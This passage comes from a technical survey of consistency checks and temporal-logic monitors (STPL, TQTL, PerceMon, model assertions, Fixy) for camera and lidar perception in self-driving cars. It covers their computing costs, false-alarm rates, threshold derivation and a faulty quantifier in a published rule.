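| Intersection over union | 85% | 76% | 79% | 43% | 49% |

An intersection-over-union threshold of 60% would separate the relabeling between frames 1 and 2 from the wrong identifier in frame 4. Six frames are far too few to justify that threshold in general, and a real object's overlap can also fall below 60% if something suddenly covers half the object.

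The right threshold also depends on the frame rate. If a pedestrian's box is 60 pixels wide and moves across the image at 400 pixels per second, it shifts by 16 pixels per frame at 25 frames per second, and consecutive boxes overlap by 73%. At 5 frames per second, it shifts by 80 pixels per frame and consecutive boxes no longer overlap.

### Identifiers and uncertainty

Like TQTL, STPL assumes that track identifiers are unique and correct. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that checks on relative positions could expose some identifier errors, as the jump rule does for identifier 3. But a tracker that matches detections by position is likely to assign a new identifier after a jump, so the rule would have no earlier position under that identifier to compare.

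Dropping the assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which STPL does not have. A formula can compare a confidence with a threshold, but it cannot express that two detections have a 0.9 probability of being the same car. Each object also has only one class. If a detector rates an object as 55% cyclist and 45% pedestrian, the monitor treats the object as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.55. Hekmatnejad and colleagues outline an extension to several classes per object but leave it for future work.

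Rectangles also limit what a rule about overlap can show. The boxes of two objects can overlap in a camera image even when one object is 30 metres behind the other, and the box around a cyclist contains a lot of background.

### Writing formulas in Python style or plain English

The missing class condition and the wrong quantifier show how easily even specialists write a formula that differs from the English requirement. In 2022, Anderson, Hekmatnejad and Fainekos, in *PyFoReL*, presented a language that resembles Python and translates programs into STPL, TQTL, STL and other temporal logics. Indentation replaces nested brackets, lines at the same level are joined by "and", and engineers can define conditions once and reuse them. This program requires that at least one frame contain two different cars:

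```
eventually:
    exists obj1, obj2:
        is_not_equal(obj1, obj2)
        is_car(obj1)
        is_car(obj2)
```

The tool reports the locations of undefined functions and indentation errors, then checks the translated formula for undeclared variables and mismatched types. These checks would not have found the mistakes described above, because the faulty formulas are grammatically correct. Anderson and colleagues had not yet finished proving that the translation preserves meaning or tested whether the language helps its users.

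More recent work uses language models to translate plain English into formulas. *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025) does this for robot manipulation tasks in SpaTiaL, another logic that combines geometric relations with time. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds a check in which a language model translates the finished SpaTiaL formula back into English as literally as possible, without guessing what the user wanted. In a second prompt, a model compares this text with the original instruction, checking the objects, spatial relations, temporal structure, and quantifiers and negations.

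This kind of check could probably find the missing class condition, since "every object" clearly differs from "all detected cars". The wrong quantifier in the jump rule would be harder to notice, because the rule's literal translation, "there is an object such that, if it is the same object, the boxes overlap", sounds almost like the intended rule.

### Searching streams for patterns

Sometimes an engineer wants to find certain scenes in a recording rather than test a rule on it. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) adapts regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, for this purpose. Frames take the place of letters, and an S4u formula describes what each frame must contain. The pattern [car][bus] matches a frame with a car followed by a frame with a bus, "|" offers a choice, and "*" allows any number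 of repetitions. A frame with several objects can match several parts of a pattern at once, so the paper's tool, STREM, follows all partial matches in parallel. It returns the matching ranges of frames.

Anderson and colleagues searched the labels of the Woven Planet driving dataset for pedestrians whose boxes overlap a cyclist's, where detectors may confuse the two classes, and found 62 sequences. They also searched for an overlap between a pedestrian and a car, then a pedestrian in the frame but no such overlap, then an overlap again. This query had 336 matches, but a match may not show one person passing behind cars, because the 2024 version cannot require the pedestrian to be the same throughout. The query can also miss such a person, because the middle part fails if any other pedestrian in the frame overlaps a car.

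*Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) adds quantifiers to remove this limitation. The pattern `[car][car]` matches two frames that may show different cars, while `∃x ← [car]. xx` requires the same car in both. The labels must then contain reliable identifiers, which brings back STPL's assumption.

The same team used the pattern search to produce more than 27,000 training examples for a small language model, which learned to name the frames that match a query in English. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the selected frames, rose from 48.5% to 87.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 84.8% in May 2025, and the team did not compare any reasoning models. For queries about the same object or all objects over time, the trained model returned exactly the right frames in only 53% of cases. That may be good enough for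 browsing a dataset, but a safety monitor needs the exact matching algorithm. Engineers still have to write the patterns for that algorithm themselves, because the system cannot translate English into spatial regular expressions.

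## Evaluating the formulas, offline and frame by frame

A program can evaluate a formula offline, on a finished recording, or online, as frames arrive. STPL's offline algorithm can use the whole recording for every verdict. PerceMon works online and can use only the frames it has stored so far. In both cases, the amount of computation depends mainly on how many objects and frames a formula compares at once.

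### Backwards through the recording

The algorithm by Hekmatnejad and colleagues turns the formula into a tree, with the outermost operator at the root and the predicates at the leaves. It then cuts the tree wherever a freeze quantifier stores a frame and evaluates the innermost piece first, because the outer pieces need its results.

Within a piece, the algorithm works backwards from the last frame. "Always φ" holds in a frame if φ holds there and "always φ" holds in the next frame, so the algorithm needs only two columns of results for each part of the formula, one for the current frame and one for the next. A second table keeps the result for each frame that the quantifier could have stored.

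Take the rule that an object must keep its class, applied to identifier 2 in the six KITTI frames. With frame 0 stored, the algorithm fills in this table from left to right:

| Frame | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | cyclist |
| Same class as in frame 0 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same class from here to the end | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

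The last entry is "no", so the object violates the rule. The algorithm then stores frame 1, starts again from the end, and repeats this for each remaining frame. Six frames take 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 steps, and 200 frames take 20,100. The total work grows roughly with the square of the recording's length.

### Several stored frames

A formula can also store several frames in variables and compare them all, and each additional variable can multiply the number of combinations by the length of the recording. If formulas may use any number of variables this way, monitoring is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in polynomial memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all of those problems. Hekmatnejad and colleagues take the hardness result from a 2006 paper by Markey and Raskin. The result is for TPTL, but it also applies to STPL because STPL contains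 TPTL.

Evaluating the formulas is difficult because they can encode a standard PSPACE-hard problem. Given letters p, q, r and so on that can each be true or false, the problem is to decide whether there is a value of p such that for both values of q there is a value of r, and so on, that makes a given condition true. A recording can encode this with two frames per letter, one for "true" and one for "false". "Eventually x." picks one of the two frames for p, "always y." goes through both frames for q, and the innermost part of the formula checks which frames the variables contain. A monitor that evaluated every formula quickly would therefore also solve every instance of this problem quickly.

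Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid the problem with a restriction they call "almost arbitrarily nested". Once a second freeze quantifier stores its frame, the part of the formula inside that quantifier can no longer use the first variable. The algorithm can then evaluate each piece separately, so the computation for the pieces adds up instead of multiplying.

Some rules break the restriction only because of how they are written. The TQTL rule about the cyclist stores a frame x and a later frame y, then compares them. Since y is always the current frame, STPL can write the limit as F − x ≤ 5 without storing y. The rule that allows one wrong label in five frames can be written with only the first frame stored, although it seems to need three. The equivalent version requires that if a frame in the window has a wrong label, all later frames in the window have the right one. Hekmatnejad and colleagues'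 rule about objects that leave on the right is outside the fragment as printed, because it compares positions stored in two successive frames.

### Objects and quantifiers

Object quantifiers multiply the work in a similar way. In a frame with m objects, each quantifier has m choices, so k nested quantifiers give up to mᵏ assignments of objects to variables. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each assignment. With three nested quantifiers, five objects give up to 125 entries, and 24 objects give up to 13,824.

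For n frames, a formula with f parts and v time variables takes time proportional to at most

mᵏ × v × f × n²

if it stays within the fragment and has no region operators. This is polynomial only if k is fixed. The puzzle above could also be encoded in a single frame with two objects, a "true" one and a "false" one, and a chain of object quantifiers. Restricting the time variables is therefore not enough, and engineers also have to limit the number of nested object quantifiers.

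Many of these quantifiers only find the same object again in another frame, as b does for object a in "for every b, if b = a, then …". The algorithm still goes through all pairs, 400 for 20 objects, although only 20 can match. A monitor that looked up the identifier directly could skip the rest.

Region operators need extra time and memory, and how much depends on the operator. The intersection of any number of upright rectangles is again an upright rectangle (or empty), so the spatial "always" needs little memory. The spatial "eventually" takes a union, which can be a long list of rectangles. If l of these operators are nested, Hekmatnejad and colleagues' bound grows with n to the power l + 1. They also propose storing regions as quadtrees, which keep dividing the image into quarters until each piece lies either inside or outside the region. The image's resolution then limits the work, but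 the limit is high.

### Measured runtimes

Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed six formulas on recordings from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, using a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i7 processor. The shortest recordings had up to 20 objects per frame and the longest up to 24.

| Rule | Nested object quantifiers | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a fixed rectangle | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
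| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| No box ever changes (compares pairs of frames) | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| No box ever changes (compares intersection and union) | 1 | 0.006 s | 0.18 s |
| A vanished object must be hidden (tests overlap) | 3 | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |
| A vanished object must be hidden (tests distance) | 3 | 1.16 s | 33.7 s |

The formulas in the third and fourth rows express the same requirement, but the fourth runs about 360 times faster on 200 frames. It checks whether the intersection of all of an object's boxes equals their union, which is true only if the boxes are identical. This check doesn't need a stored frame or a second object variable. The way an engineer writes a rule can therefore affect running time more than the requirement itself does.

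The second row agrees well with the theory. Eight times as many frames and 1.2 times as many objects should multiply the time by 8² × 1.2², or about 92, and the measured factor is 86. This formula compares each frame only with the next one, so a better algorithm would not need quadratic time.

To isolate the effect of the number of objects, the team ran the overlap version of the rule about vanished objects on artificial recordings of 25 frames. This version has three quantifiers, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight. The measured times for 5, 10, 20 and 40 objects were 0.06, 0.44, 2.4 and 20 seconds, so the three doublings multiplied the time by 7.4, 5.5 and 8.3.

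At 10 frames per second, 200 frames last 20 seconds, and three of the six formulas take longer than that to evaluate. This hardly matters when an engineer checks a few recordings after a test drive, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues concede that their algorithm may be too slow for very large datasets. They suggest evaluating object assignments in parallel, or first searching for relevant scenes with spatial regular expressions and running STPL only on the matches.

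### Keeping up with the stream

The backward algorithm starts at the last frame, which does not exist yet while the vehicle is driving. Rules about the past avoid this problem. "φ has held so far" is true if φ holds now and "φ has held so far" was true in the previous frame, so the monitor only has to store one true-or-false value.

Formulas with time limits need more memory. A monitor for "a cyclist appeared within the last five frames" can keep those frames and search them each time. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2026) describes a monitor that marks future frames instead. If a cyclist appears in frame 10, the monitor marks frames 10 to 15, and in frame 13 it only checks whether that frame is marked. Overlapping marks merge into one interval, so the marks for a cyclist who stays in view take up very little memory.

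Metric temporal logic has time intervals like those of STL but no quantifier over objects, so a perception monitor would need separate propositions for each object. These would still not be enough for a rule that compares an object's current confidence or bounding box with an earlier one, because the monitor also needs the old values.

### PerceMon

PerceMon keeps the old values by storing whole frames. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote its core as a C++ library that takes an STQL formula and then receives one frame at a time. It stores the frames in a buffer and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The buffer's size depends on the formula's history (how many frames back it refers to) and its horizon (how many frames ahead). A rule that compares the current frame with the previous one needs two frames, while the cyclist rule needs six, the current frame and the five after it.

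PerceMon returns one verdict for each frame as soon as the horizon is complete. The "always" at the start of most rules is unnecessary because the monitor evaluates the rest of the formula for every frame. But an "always" without a time limit inside a rule would need an infinite buffer, as in the class rule, which covers an object's entire future. An engineer can instead require that each object have the same class as in the previous frame. This is equivalent for an object that is present in every frame, but if the object disappears for a frame, the new rule cannot detect a change of class across the gap.

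The library connects to other software through small adapters. Balakrishnan and colleagues built one for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. In their test setup, CARLA, a driving simulator that renders realistic street scenes, publishes camera images on one topic, YOLO and the tracker publish their outputs on others, and PerceMon evaluates the formulas on these outputs.

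The programs only need to use the same message format, so the detector can be written in C and the tracker in Python. The same monitor could run on a real vehicle that uses ROS, although the team tested it only in the simulator.

Balakrishnan and colleagues timed two rules, one about consistent detections and one about overlapping boxes. Both rules compare a frame with the previous one and use two nested object quantifiers. The assignment counts come from the formula mᵏ, and the times are the researchers' averages per frame.

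| Average number of objects | Assignments (m²) | Detection rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7.0 µs | 7.3 µs |
| 5 | 25 | 14 µs | 23 µs |
| 10 | 100 | 540 µs | 630 µs |

As the number of objects rises from 2 to 10, the number of assignments grows by a factor of 25, but the computing time grows by factors of 77 and 86. Most of this increase comes between 5 and 10 objects, where the time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of objects. Two nested quantifiers cannot explain that, and the paper gives no other reason. Some frames may contain many more objects than the average of 10, or the program may have reached a limit of the computer's fast memory.

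At 10 objects, the slower rule still takes only 0.63 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time between frames at 10 frames per second. At a crowded junction with 50 objects, it would take about 16 milliseconds if the time grows quadratically, which is still acceptable. If the time grows with the fifth power, it would take about two seconds, far too slow for a monitor on the road. The three averages are not enough to determine which estimate is closer, and a vehicle would also need a limit on the worst-case time.

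The paper's simulated scenes, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road, are meant to provoke perception errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues report computing times, but not how many errors the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised.

### The cost of looking ahead

For rules with a horizon, waiting for frames can take far longer than computing the result. Five frames at 10 frames per second last half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres. The same car moves less than a centimetre in the 0.63 milliseconds PerceMon takes for its calculation.

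Ulus leaves out future operators. To evaluate them without a delay, a monitor would have to track the possible continuations, which takes exponential effort in the worst case. With a delay, he argues, the verdict may come too late to be useful in a system that has to react. This argument is convincing for a monitor that can trigger the brakes, but a late verdict is still useful in a log file.

The delay is often avoidable. The cyclist rule looks five frames ahead from a confident detection. An engineer can rewrite it to look back, so that an object confidently detected as a cyclist in any of the last five frames must still be labeled a cyclist now. Both versions forbid the same streams, but the second can raise the alarm in the frame where the label changes.

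This doesn't help with rules that give the detector time to recover. If a lost object has five frames to reappear, no monitor can report a violation before the fifth frame, however the formula is written. A limit of two frames would shorten the wait to 0.2 seconds, or about 3 metres at 50 km/h, but the monitor would also raise an alarm for an object that reappears in the third frame.

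## Consistency checks that need no ground truth

A consistency check is a rule that correct perception should satisfy and that a monitor can test on the outputs alone. The rules about stable classes, jumping boxes and hidden objects are examples. An alarm is weaker evidence of an error when correct outputs often break the rule.

### What a violation proves

A check is sound if every correct output satisfies it. A violation of a sound check proves that at least one output is wrong, but a pass does not prove that the outputs are correct, because wrong outputs can also satisfy the check.

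Few useful checks are strictly sound. "No road user moves faster than 150 metres per second" is sound, but it catches only gross errors. The rule that an object must keep its class catches many more errors, but it also flags a detector for correctly relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian when the cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) compares a camera detector with a lidar detector and concludes from any disagreement that at least one is wrong. This holds only if the object is visible to both sensors and they record it at the same moment. If the lidar data are 50 milliseconds older than the image, a car crossing at 20 metres per second has moved a metre between the two recordings.

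An alarm also does not show which output is wrong. If an object is labeled a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, either label could be wrong, or the tracker may have given two people the same identifier. Kang and colleagues inspected a sample of alarms about objects that appeared only briefly and found that some came from wrong identifiers, although the detections were correct.

A pass is weak evidence that a frame contains no error. Suppose that 50 frames in 1,000 contain an error and that a sound check catches 20 of them. The other 980 frames pass, and 30 of them contain an error, so a pass lowers the probability of an error from 5% to about 3%. The number of frames with errors that the check cannot catch stays the same.

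Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, propose TQTL as a quality measure that needs no labels, and use it to compare YOLO with SqueezeDet. But a detector that reports fewer objects has fewer chances to break a rule, so a low number of violations can also mean that it misses many objects. This limits how far violations can replace labels in rating a detector.

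### What the checks compare

Every check compares an output with something else, and what the output is compared with largely determines which errors the check can reveal. Names in quotation marks refer to Kang and colleagues' checks.

| Compared with the output | Example | Correct output that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The same object at other times | An object must not vanish and return within a second ("flicker") | A pedestrian passes behind a van |
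| Other objects in the frame | Three vehicle boxes must not overlap heavily ("multibox") | Parked cars seen from a low angle |
| Another sensor | Lidar boxes must match camera boxes ("agree") | An object outside the camera's view |
| A map | No car may be inside a building | A car in a new gap that the map does not show |
| Physics | No pedestrian may move at 20 m/s | A passenger standing on an open truck |
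| The same detector on an altered image | Boxes must stay in place when the image gets slightly brighter | A faint object that the change hides |

Comparing detections over time reveals changes, so it cannot expose a phantom pedestrian who stands still in every frame. A second sensor can expose the phantom unless it produces the same error. A map helps with fixed structures, but it can be out of date, and the vehicle must know its own position to use it. If the position estimate is off by two metres, correctly detected cars next to a wall can appear to be inside the building.

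Checks on altered images need extra runs of the detector. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) applies several mild changes to an image that leave its geometry intact, then measures how well the resulting boxes overlap. In tests on KITTI and Open Images, differences in the score matched the direction of differences in label-based measures such as F1 in more than 90% of cases. The score cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every version of the image.

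Kang and colleagues list another test that can expose such a miss. It inserts an artificial car into the image and checks whether the detector reports it. The right answer is known because the monitor added the car. But a detector that finds the artificial car may still miss real ones.

### Deriving a threshold from motion and frame rate

The jump rule requires consecutive boxes of an object to overlap by at least 30%. Whether correct outputs satisfy it depends on the object's length L, its speed v and the frame rate f. Between two frames the object moves v/f, so the share of the new box that lies inside the old one is

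1 − v / (L × f)

or zero if this value is negative. A bicycle 1.8 metres long that crosses at 5 metres per second moves 0.5 metres between frames at 10 Hz (10 frames per second) and keeps an overlap of 72%. At 2 Hz it moves 2.5 metres, which is more than its length, so the boxes do not overlap at all. The same rule that works at 10 Hz then raises a false alarm in every frame.

Solving the formula for f gives v / (0.7 × L), the lowest frame rate at which a correctly detected object still satisfies the rule.

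| Object crossing the view | Overlap at 25 Hz | Overlap at 10 Hz | Overlap at 2 Hz | Lowest rate for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, 1.8 m, 5 m/s | 89% | 72% | 0% | 4.0 Hz |
| Car, 4.5 m, 14 m/s | 88% | 69% | 0% | 4.4 Hz |
| Walking pedestrian, 0.5 m, 1.5 m/s | 88% | 70% | 0% | 4.3 Hz |
| Running pedestrian, 0.5 m, 4 m/s | 68% | 20% | 0% | 11.4 Hz |

At 10 Hz the rule works for everyone except the runner, who may be the person the vehicle most needs to track. The formula also assumes a perfect detector, but real boxes shift and change size slightly between frames, so the threshold needs a margin.

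Kang and colleagues ran into this limit with nuScenes. The dataset's 2 Hz rate was too slow for their flicker check, so they used only the checks for overlapping vehicles and for agreement between camera and lidar, which need data from only a single moment.

A threshold loose enough that no correct object breaks the rule also lets large errors pass. At 10 Hz, a limit of 30% lets the box of a 4.5-metre car jump by 3.15 metres from one frame to the next, equivalent to a speed of 113 km/h. The detector could place a parked car almost a full lane to the side without the monitor reporting it. Separate thresholds for each class, or a prediction from the object's earlier speed, would tighten the rule.

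The vehicle's own motion also shifts objects in the camera image. When a vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, its camera rotates by 2 degrees between frames at 10 Hz. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away covers only about 1 degree of the view, so the boxes in consecutive frames don't overlap even if the person stands still. The monitor has to correct for the rotation or compare positions on the ground instead of in the image to avoid a burst of false alarms at every junction.

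Dropped frames have the same effect as a lower frame rate. If two frames in a row go missing at 10 Hz, the bicycle has moved 1.5 metres by the next frame and its overlap falls to 17%. A more robust rule uses the time stamps to limit the distance to a maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time. Otherwise the engineer needs an exception for low frame rates, like the one in Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule about falling confidence.

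Limits on speed need a margin as well. If a detector locates a parked car to within 20 centimetres, the error can be 20 centimetres to the left in one frame and 20 to the right in the next. At 10 Hz, the car then seems to move at 4 metres per second. Averaging over a second reduces this to 0.4 metres per second but delays the alarm.

### How false alarms add up

With 20 objects in view at 10 frames per second, a monitor checks a single rule 200 times a second. If correct outputs break the rule in 0.1% of checks, the monitor raises a false alarm every five seconds on average, or 720 an hour. Correct outputs would have to break the rule in only about 1 in 7 million checks to keep the average to no more than one false alarm in ten hours of driving.

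The share of correct alarms depends on the detector as much as on the rule. Suppose 1% of the checks involve an error the rule can catch, and the monitor raises two correct alarms and 0.2 false ones a second. Then 91% of its alarms are correct. If a better detector makes a hundredth as many of these errors, correct alarms drop to one every 50 seconds while false alarms stay at 0.2 a second, so only 9% are correct. Kang and colleagues report that 88 to 100% of the alarms they sampled pointed to real detector errors, but this share would be lower for a more accurate detector.

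Requiring two violations in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if they were independent, because their causes tend to last. A turn or a walk behind a parked van takes several seconds. If false alarms were independent, the requirement would reduce them from one every five seconds to one every 83 minutes. If half of them are followed by another for the same object, the monitor still raises one every ten seconds. Removing a known cause, for example by correcting for the camera's rotation, can therefore help more than waiting for a second violation.

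Errors that produce no visible inconsistency are harder to detect, and monitors that look for them have far higher false-alarm rates. *TRIM*, which uses a lidar detector's internal activations to find missed objects, has a false-alarm rate of 24% when it catches half of the misses, 50% when it catches 80%, and 76% when it catches 95%. These rates are too high for the signal to trigger braking, but it could help select recordings for people to inspect.

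### Rules that cannot fail

A monitor that never raises an alarm may have a good detector or a bad formula. PerceMon's jump rule, which has the wrong quantifier, shows how easily the second case goes unnoticed. Balakrishnan and colleagues print it in the same form in the published conference paper and in the preprint. In STPL notation, with ⊖ for "in the previous frame", it reads

∀a@x, ⊖ ∃b, ( b = a → Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(a)) )

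As a result, any object other than a in the previous frame is enough to make the formula true.

There are two ways to repair the formula. One keeps "if … then" and changes the quantifier:

∀a@x, ⊖ ∀b, ( b = a → Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(a)) )

The other keeps "there is" and replaces "if … then" with "and":

∀a@x, ⊖ ∃b, ( b = a ∧ Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(σ(a)) )

The two repairs differ in how they treat an object that has just appeared.

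| Previous frame contains | As printed | With "for every" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and other objects | always passes | tests the overlap | tests the overlap |
| only a | tests the overlap | tests the overlap | tests the overlap |
| only other objects | passes | passes | alarm |
| no objects | alarm | passes | alarm |

A rule about jumps should use the version with "for every", since a new object has no earlier box to jump from. ⊖ has to count as true in the first frame of a recording, or the monitor raises an alarm for every object in that frame. The version with "and" fits rules that also require the object to have been there before. Balakrishnan and colleagues use it correctly in their other rule, on consistent detections.

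The simulated scenes had 2 to 10 objects on average, so a monitor that evaluated the formula as printed could almost never have reported a jump. This probably went unnoticed because the paper's results concern computing times.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the same combination of "there is" and "if … then" in a general template for following an object by its identifier. They avoid the mistake in both the worked example that requires an object to remain for two more frames and the one that requires some object to move right.

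Testing a rule on data that must violate it is a simple way to find such faults. An engineer can take a recording, move one box across the image in a single frame and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. The recording must contain several objects, because the faulty formula behaves correctly when there is only one. Counting how often a rule's trigger condition was true also helps, since a count of zero means the monitor has not tested anything.

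Ordinary programs can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues illustrate the camera-lidar comparison with a short function that loops over the lidar boxes and counts those without an overlapping camera box. If the lidar detector outputs nothing, the count is zero, which looks like perfect agreement. The function would also miss every object that only the camera detects. A second loop over the camera boxes would solve both problems.

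### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues call their checks model assertions, after the assertions in code that stop a program when a value is impossible. A model assertion is any Python function that takes recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found nothing. For example, the score could be the number of objects that flicker. Scores have no fixed unit, and the library uses only their order.

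For the most common checks, engineers supply only a function that returns an object's identifier, another that returns the attributes that must stay the same, and a time limit T. The library then checks that the attributes match and that each object switches between present and absent at most once within T seconds. A car can therefore drive into view and stay, but it fails the check if it appears, vanishes and reappears within T seconds.

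TQTL can express the flicker part of this check. If n is the number of frames in T seconds, the formula is

□ x. ∀id@x, □ y. □ z. ( (x < y ∧ y < z ∧ z ≤ x + n ∧ present(z, id)) → present(y, id) )

or "if an object is present in two frames less than T apart, it is present in every frame between them." Written this way, the formula stores three frames, which puts it outside the fragment that Hekmatnejad and colleagues' algorithm can evaluate efficiently. A Python function only needs to go through the window once and count the switches.

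Python also gives access to the raw image, and most engineers already know it. None of the six assertions that Kang and colleagues tested took more than 60 lines, including helper functions. But they concede that some rules about time would be easier to write in a specialised language, and that they had not thoroughly tested their assertions in real-time systems. A tool also generally cannot work out from a Python function how many frames it needs or how long it will run, whereas PerceMon gets its buffer size from the formula. These limits are a strong argument for temporal logic on a vehicle, where the monitor has to finish before the next frame. Python is usually more practical for searching recordings overnight.

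The library can also propose corrections. It replaces an inconsistent class with the object's most common one, and a function written by the engineer can estimate a missing box from neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues used such corrections as training labels for a detector on traffic-camera video. Training on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check, raised the detector's mAP from 34.4% to 49.9% without any new human labels.

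However, training on the corrections can make the check less useful. If a detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in three frames out of five, correcting to the most common class makes all five labels wrong. A detector trained on those labels becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, and the monitor no longer flags the error. Engineers therefore still need some human labels to check whether fewer alarms mean fewer errors.

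### Learning what is normal from labeled data

Model assertions require engineers to think of every possible error and to choose severity scores that reflect how likely each one is, and both tasks are difficult. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by using the labels that a developer of self-driving cars already has. Engineers only name measurable features, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object, and the system, Fixy, learns from the labels which values are common for each class.

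Fixy first groups boxes that overlap, within a frame and from one frame to the next, so that it can look at an object's whole track. For each feature it fits a smooth curve to the values in the labels and reads off how plausible a new value is. The score of a track is the average of the logarithms. In Kang and colleagues' example, a detector reports a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. With plausibilities of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

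(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

The meaning of a high score depends on what Fixy is used to find. To find objects that human labelers have missed, Fixy ranks plausible tracks without a human label first, because they are probably real objects. To find the detector's own errors, which is the relevant use when there is no ground truth, it replaces each plausibility p with 1 − p. The truck then scores −0.40. A phantom with plausibilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 would score −0.03 and rank above it.

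This can expose errors that the handwritten checks miss, such as a box that keeps changing in an unlikely way around a truck the detector reports in every frame. No one has to decide in advance how much change is too much. The choice of features still matters. A car's box standing on its end has the same volume as one lying flat, so a system that checks only volume and speed would accept it.

The average also treats brief errors differently from a temporal formula. The worst frame determines the result of "always φ", but a single impossible value in a track with 100 plausible ones barely changes the average, so a car that jumps once ends up far down the list. Conversely, a rare but real vehicle, such as a mobile crane, can rank high in every frame because few labels resemble it.

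Fixy produces a ranking, which suits a team that has time to inspect ten cases per scene. A monitor on the road would need a fixed limit above which it raises an alarm, and that brings back the problem of false alarms. Speed would be less of an obstacle, since Fixy takes under five seconds on one processor core for a 15-second scene. But Kang and colleagues aimed to process finished recordings, where a track's score can include frames that a monitor on the road would not have yet.

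### Learned rules that people can still read

A more recent approach also uses logical rules but learns them from data. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes error-detecting rules of the form "if the model predicts class α and at least one of these conditions holds, the prediction is wrong." For the class "car", a condition might be that the box is more than twice as high as it is wide, which would flag the narrow "car" in the KITTI example. People design the possible conditions, and an algorithm uses labeled data to choose which to include for each class. One version makes the alarms as precise as possible while limiting how many correct predictions the system flags and discards.

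*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models in Novel Environments* (2025) applies such rules to several models at once. It combines the rules with knowledge about which predictions can be true together. When predictions contradict each other, it uses abduction (reasoning from an observation back to a possible cause) to find a set of errors that would explain the contradiction. This works during operation and does not require retraining the models.

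In both approaches, people design the conditions, so they need to know roughly what causes errors. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) instead takes the conditions from a learned error detector. That saves work in a new environment, but an engineer can no longer read a condition and think of a correct output that would violate it, as with the cyclist who gets off the bicycle. An alarm then means that a prediction resembles earlier errors, and its reliability depends on how closely the road resembles the training data.

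## What the checks have found in driving datasets

Researchers have run temporal-logic monitors and other consistency checks on recordings from KITTI, nuScenes and several smaller collections. Their results support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a monitor finds violations, which takes only a recording and a rule to show. The second is that the violations are real errors, which someone has to confirm by inspecting the alarms. The third is that the monitor finds most of the real errors, which also requires someone to search the frames without an alarm, a far larger job.

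### Precision and recall of a monitor

A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that point to a real error. Its recall is the share of real errors that trigger an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 frames and raises an alarm in 50. An engineer inspects those 50 and finds a real error in 48, so the precision is 96%. Both of the following recordings fit this result.

| | Alarm (A and B) | No alarm, recording A | No alarm, recording B |
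|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an error | 48 | 12 | 432 |
| Frames without an error | 2 | 938 | 518 |

The monitor catches 48 of 60 errors in recording A, a recall of 80%, and 48 of 480 in recording B, a recall of 10%. The engineer cannot tell the recordings apart because they differ only in frames nobody has inspected.

The engineer could tell recording A from recording B by inspecting another 50 frames, chosen at random from those without an alarm. On average, these would contain fewer than one error in recording A and about 23 in recording B. Distinguishing 90% recall from 80% would require inspecting most of the 950 frames without an alarm, since they would contain about 5 errors at 90% and about 12 at 80%.

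### Violations of temporal-logic rules

Early work with TQTL mostly concerned violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues used it in 2019 to compare YOLO with SqueezeDet on unlabeled video. Such a comparison can be useful without anyone checking each violation, as long as false alarms affect both detectors equally. The KITTI recording in which SqueezeDet labeled a cyclist as a pedestrian for two frames is slightly stronger evidence, because a person can confirm the error from the images. But one confirmed error shows only that the rule can catch such errors. Both detectors are also about ten years old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

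Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated KITTI's human labels as if a detector had produced them and checked them against the rule that a vanished object must be hidden. Their monitor found mismatches in recording 0018 of the tracking benchmark. A person can judge a violation of this rule fairly easily by looking at the next image to see whether the object is still visible. A few examples are enough to support their claim that STPL can find inconsistent labels in public datasets, but not to estimate how many labels are wrong or what share of them the rule would find.

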